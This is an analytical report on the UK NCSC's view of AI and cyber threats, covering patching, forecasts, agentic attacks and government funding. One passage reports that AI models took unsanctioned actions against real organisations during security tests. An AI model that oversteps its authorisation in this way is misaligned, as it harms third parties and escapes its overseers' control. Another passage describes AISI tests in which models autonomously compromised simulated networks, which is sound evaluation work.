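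Better sorting also helps, but it would still miss some of the flaws that attackers use. If a method picked out 5,000 of the 100,000 flaws as urgent and caught nine in ten of those being exploited, one urgent patch in four would fix a flaw under real attack, compared with one in 71 across all 100,000. Another 140 exploited flaws would still be among those that staff had set aside.

A stable 1.4% is also only partly reassuring, because if the total number of flaws doubles, the number exploited doubles too. That seems to conflict with Martin's report that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with discovery, but both may be true, because attackers can use more flaws without carrying out more attacks. Flaws found in October have had little time to attract attackers, so the share for 2026 could still change.

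Repairs look much slower in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck's review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% of these flaws were therefore marked as fixed.

The real number of repairs is probably higher than 217. Mozilla's 271 Firefox fixes alone exceed that figure, so the ledger cannot list all of them as separate repairs, and maintainers may fix flaws without anyone updating the entry. But even if the true number were five times as large, nearly four in five flaws would still be unfixed. Mozilla and the government departments had staff assigned to repair their own code, whereas maintainers who receive reports from outside may have nobody to assign. Whitehouse's October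 2025 warning about capacity looks strongest in their case.

### Counting bugs or removing their causes

Rising totals of recorded vulnerabilities are a poor measure of danger, partly because recording practices differ. According to its documentation, the Linux kernel's team is overly cautious and gives a vulnerability number to any bug fix it identifies as possibly relevant to security, so a thousand numbered fixes do not mean there are a thousand ways to break into a hospital's systems. One flaw in an internet-facing gateway may matter more than all of them. Whitehouse's advice already accounts for this, since he ranks systems by exposure before ranking the flaws in them.

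Brad Arkin, who has run security at large software companies, thinks the industry puts too much effort into sorting and fixing individual bugs and too little into making entire classes of them harmless. Wilson (2026) reports this view in the notes to a July podcast, *What to do 'til the bugpocalypse gets here*. Several well-funded projects to deal with AI-found flaws were already under way and seemed to overlap. Wilson described the bugpocalypse as "late-running", which gave defenders some time to work on making classes of bugs harmless.

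Whitehouse largely agrees. A month before the patch wave post, he gave a talk on CHERI, the memory-safe processor design. In his slides, *CHERI* (Whitehouse, 2026), he set three tasks for its supporters: measure the returns, produce evidence that no other strategy for memory safety works better at scale, and measure the cost of adoption and "reduce relentlessly".

His difference with Arkin is mostly about timing. A customer can install a patch this week, but has to wait for somebody to build and sell equipment with the new processors. Meanwhile, the time a software maker spends on individual reports leaves less for redesign, so the patch wave could delay the work that would make later waves smaller. Removing one class of flaw also leaves the others. CHERI would protect the gateway from a takeover, but it would not have prevented the government's GitHub flaw, where the computer used its memory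 correctly and ran a stranger's command.

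## How soon AI changes the cyber threat: forecasts, incidents and the government's response

The urgency of the patch wave depends on how soon attackers use AI. The NCSC has published three forecasts of this since January 2024, each covering roughly the next two years. Its assessment team produced them using classified intelligence and material from industry and academia. Whitehouse was chief technology officer when all three appeared, but he has no documented role in them.

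### Three forecasts, 2024 to 2026

In these documents, phrases such as "highly likely" refer to set ranges of percentages, defined in a probability yardstick that British intelligence analysts share. "Realistic possibility", for example, means 40% to just under 50%, which is more likely than it sounds. There are gaps between the ranges, and no phrase covers exactly 50%.

| Published | Judgement | Phrase | Probability |
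|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI increases the volume and impact of attacks over two years | Almost certain | 95% or more |
| January 2024 | More advanced uses of AI in attacks appear before 2025 | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| May 2025 | Critical systems become more vulnerable by 2027 if defences lag | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| May 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks, from start to finish, by 2027 | Unlikely | 25–35% |
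| May 2025 | Everyone has access to AI for defence by 2027 | Remote chance | 5% or less |
| November 2026 | A ransomware attack on critical infrastructure uses AI-powered malware by 2028 | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| November 2026 | China, Russia and other states routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028 | Highly likely | 80–90% |

In January 2024 the NCSC expected AI to help attackers mainly with deception, because language models can write phishing emails without the mistakes that often give them away. Its report, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, rated how much each type of attacker would gain. Novice criminals would get a "significant uplift" in phishing, from a low base, while organised crime groups would get a "minimal uplift" in malware and exploits. Finding vulnerabilities would still take human experts. The forecast assumed no major breakthrough in AI during the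 period.

Sixteen months later, in May 2025, the minister Pat McFadden launched the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* at CYBERUK. The NCSC now judged that the most significant development would highly likely be AI help with finding flaws and writing exploits. Attackers were already exploiting newly disclosed flaws within days. The NCSC also dropped its earlier assumption that there would be no breakthrough, writing instead that "technical surprise is likely". It warned that AI developers might put a fast release ahead of security, which is close to Whitehouse's argument about the market, though the document does not name him.

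The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), which accompanied the 2026 Annual Review, extended the forecast to 2028. By 2026 the centre was making judgements about particular states and targets. The ransomware forecast is in the review itself, according to Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026). Richard Horne had given an early version of the outlook in June, which put a date on Whitehouse's warning about technical debt. He said that by 2028 attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

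In all three rounds, the NCSC has expected AI to make existing techniques faster and cheaper, and it still does not expect attackers to hand most operations over to autonomous systems, according to O'Sullivan (2026), in *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*.

Some of these forecasts are hard to test. The forecast of a near-certain rise in the volume of attacks gives no baseline or amount, so almost any increase would seem to confirm it. The ransomware forecast is easier to check, if investigators can tell whether AI powered the malware. Even then, if it turned out wrong, that alone would prove little, because events rated 80–90% likely should fail to happen 10–20% of the time.

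### The August statement on "unsanctioned actions"

In summer 2026, AI models from several companies acted without authorisation against real organisations and people during security tests. In an August statement published in UKTN's *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models*, Whitehouse called the events a "serious reminder of the risks AI capabilities pose". He said that AI must have strong safeguards and real-time oversight "from the outset", and plans for responding to the unexpected, because detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough.

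Oversight and detection differ largely in speed. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 360 actions an hour, so if somebody reads the log after a twelve-hour night, it has already taken 4,320. But if a person had to approve every action, they would face 360 decisions an hour, and the agent would lose most of its value. Workable oversight probably means software that blocks dangerous actions automatically and refers a few doubtful ones to a person. In his statement, Whitehouse did not discuss this or say who should enforce the safeguards, and the government's AI code of practice is voluntary.

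AISI, which had just published findings from its own test, told UKTN that harm could come from agents working "in an internal research or privileged-access setting", as well as from people misusing public models. This poses a problem for the remedies Whitehouse proposed in 2024 and 2025. Better information helps buyers choose safer products, but nobody had bought anything in this case. The organisations affected were third parties, like the hospital patients in the gateway example, so liability would fit the case better than a certificate.

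### Who gains from AI

Whitehouse is worried about the next few years and fairly optimistic about what follows. In October 2025 he predicted a "painful correction" but expected things to be better in the end. A year later, in CTO at NCSC, he wrote that Microsoft's record month of fixes showed the benefit that "mature vendors and their customers/users" were getting from the forced correction. Once customers install the fixes, attackers can no longer use those flaws against them.

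Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, made a gloomier argument in September 2026. His post, *One does not simply defend agentically* (NCSC, 2026), opens with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems political. An attacker's AI agent gets a clear signal because an exploit either works or fails, but defence often has no such signal. Defenders also have to work on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the outage it was supposed to prevent. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, quotes Chismon's conclusion that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can".

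Suppose an attacker's tool has a 1% chance of working on each try. After 100 independent tries, the attacker has a 63% chance of having got in at least once, and the failed tries lose the attacker almost nothing, so even a tool this unreliable is useful. A defender's tool that is right 99% of the time has the same 63% chance of breaking something over 100 changes to a live network, so the defender may have to reject it.

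Chismon suggested that defenders start by using AI for low-risk jobs, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts, and judge anything more ambitious by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. A bad summary wastes an analyst's morning, but an agent that rewrites the gateway's firewall rules could cut off everyone working from home.

His argument applies much less to searching source code. The gateway's maker can run an AI model over its own code all night without disconnecting anyone, and confirm a flaw by testing it on a spare machine. Defenders get a clear signal there too, which is why Mozilla and the government teams could find so much so quickly. Problems start when the patch reaches a live system. Whitehouse's optimism therefore looks soundest for software makers with enough staff and customers who update automatically, and weakest for a hospital that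 can't risk restarting its equipment.

The two men may not disagree. Whitehouse was talking about the eventual outcome, and Chismon about the period before automated defence is ready, which he said would take "time, effort, and research". Neither gave a date. Whitehouse linked to Chismon's post in CTO at NCSC on 26 September without comment.

### The attacks arrive

When Chismon's post appeared, the warnings about AI's effect on the cyber threat seemed premature or exaggerated. Martin observed that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months without a comparable rise in cyber attacks, and Whitehouse's newsletter that week opened with "nothing overly of note".

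On 24 November, Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon (2026), in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, wrote on the NCSC website about a rise since September in attacks that used "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs, designed for authorised security testing, let AI agents carry out many steps of an attack. Some victims temporarily lost services and others had their systems compromised. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that the attacks affected organisations in several sectors, and that the attackers paired the frameworks with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers.

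On 14 November Whitehouse wrote in CTO at NCSC that the flaws used in the attacks were "low sophistication and well understood", and called the activity "the new normal". A week later he wrote that the "forced correction" was continuing. He had used that phrase in May for a rush of software updates, but now he applied it to the attacks, which were forcing a correction on organisations that had not corrected their own systems. By 28 November he was writing that agentic activity was "driving the tempo", and he told CTO at NCSC readers to get their external attack surface under management.

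The size of the rise is unclear because the NCSC gave no figures. The frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, so they may account for a larger share of detected attacks than of damage. Attackers may also have swapped older tools for AI ones, in which case AI-assisted attacks could rise faster than attacks overall. Still, reports of downtime and compromised systems are evidence of real harm. Whittaker (2026), in *this week in security*, included AI hacks that degraded public services among the main news of early December.

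In 2024 the NCSC said that if attackers were using AI effectively, there would be more attacks, with greater complexity and impact. In autumn 2026 there were more attacks, but they were little more complex. None of the weaknesses was new, and Kris B and colleagues thought good security practice could have prevented nearly everything they had seen. That supports Whitehouse's advice on reducing exposure, but it also means the attacks so far provide little evidence about the harder case, in which AI finds and uses zero-days.

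### What a simulated network can prove

Much of the evidence for that harder case comes from tests. Whitehouse's July caveat in CTO at NCSC applies here, because a test network may have few machines, weak defences and a route in that its designers left on purpose. Success on such a network shows that a model can follow a route prepared for it.

A December result from the AI Security Institute (AISI) partly answers this objection. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI then consulted the NCSC and built harder networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, working without human help, compromised the hardest of these networks, Zero Energy, in every completed run. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted attack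 route. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never compromised it.

*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its attempts against one network, Zero Energy. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed 12 times out of 12 about one time in twenty. Because every run used the same network, the results are better evidence of how the model performs against Zero Energy than against networks in general.

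The test had three other limits. No security team was defending the network, AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The lack of defenders matters a lot if AI attacks are as noisy as the NCSC found in November, because a competent team might have noticed and stopped them. But the test is more realistic for the many organisations that have nobody monitoring their networks overnight.

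With the safeguards switched off, the test used a setup that a customer could not simply repeat with the public model, but the models still had the underlying skill. The effect of the extra access is harder to assess, because the successful runs cannot show how often the models would have got in without it.

The result also makes the NCSC's 2025 forecast look less likely to hold. The NCSC judged that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027, and with a year still to run, AISI has seen a model complete a difficult attack by itself. The forecast has not failed, because a simulation without defenders falls short of an advanced attack on a real organisation.

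Whitehouse's colleague Peter Haigh wrote the NCSC's response, published the same day as AISI's findings. KBY Technologies reported that he called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". Whitehouse has no documented role in the test or in Haigh's post. Whitehouse's July caveat is about extrapolation, but Haigh's advice on exposure and patching depends little on extrapolation, because it would be sound even for an organisation whose network GPT-6.2 Astra could not break into.

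### The government's response

The public warnings had become more urgent well before December. On 22 June the heads of the cyber security agencies of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) described it as a rare step and noted that the agencies called cyber risk a matter for an organisation's leaders as well as its technicians. As Martin reported, the agencies wrote of AI's transformation of attack and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months". The NCSC later dated the start of the rise to September, about three months after the statement. That makes the agencies' timing look good, although a flood of simple attacks is less than the fundamental change they had predicted. Whitehouse has no documented part in the statement.

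In October, the Chancellor announced £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a project to build AI agents that detect and respond to attacks, and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. The NCSC will also run a new AI cyber security centre in Manchester. The combined £130 million is less than 1% of the annual cost of malicious cyber activity to British organisations, estimated at £14.7 billion in government research cited by the NCSC.

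A month earlier, Chismon described a problem that Cyber Shield has to solve. He does not think anyone can yet rely on agents to defend live systems. The NCSC is preparing a research agenda on AI for cyber defence as part of the project. The centre for finding weaknesses raises Whitehouse's older worry that the owners of vulnerable systems lack the staff to deal with what it finds. Whitehouse has no documented role in Cyber Shield, the centre or the AI chapter of the research problem book, which the NCSC announced in the same month, though his job may well have given him a say in the chapter. His influence is easier to trace in the October promise to consult on liability.

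Horne launched the 2026 Annual Review on 3 November and warned of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. Whitehouse has no documented part in the review. According to the review, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year to 31 August, gave support in 337 cases and classed 80 as nationally significant, or about three every two weeks. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four ways: attacks on public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts and attacks on remote services such as the gateway.

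The count missed the autumn rise because it stopped at the end of August. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill may lead to better figures, since it would make regulated organisations report significant incidents to the NCSC within 24 hours. The figures would still leave out most ordinary companies, and somebody would have to work out which attacks had used AI.
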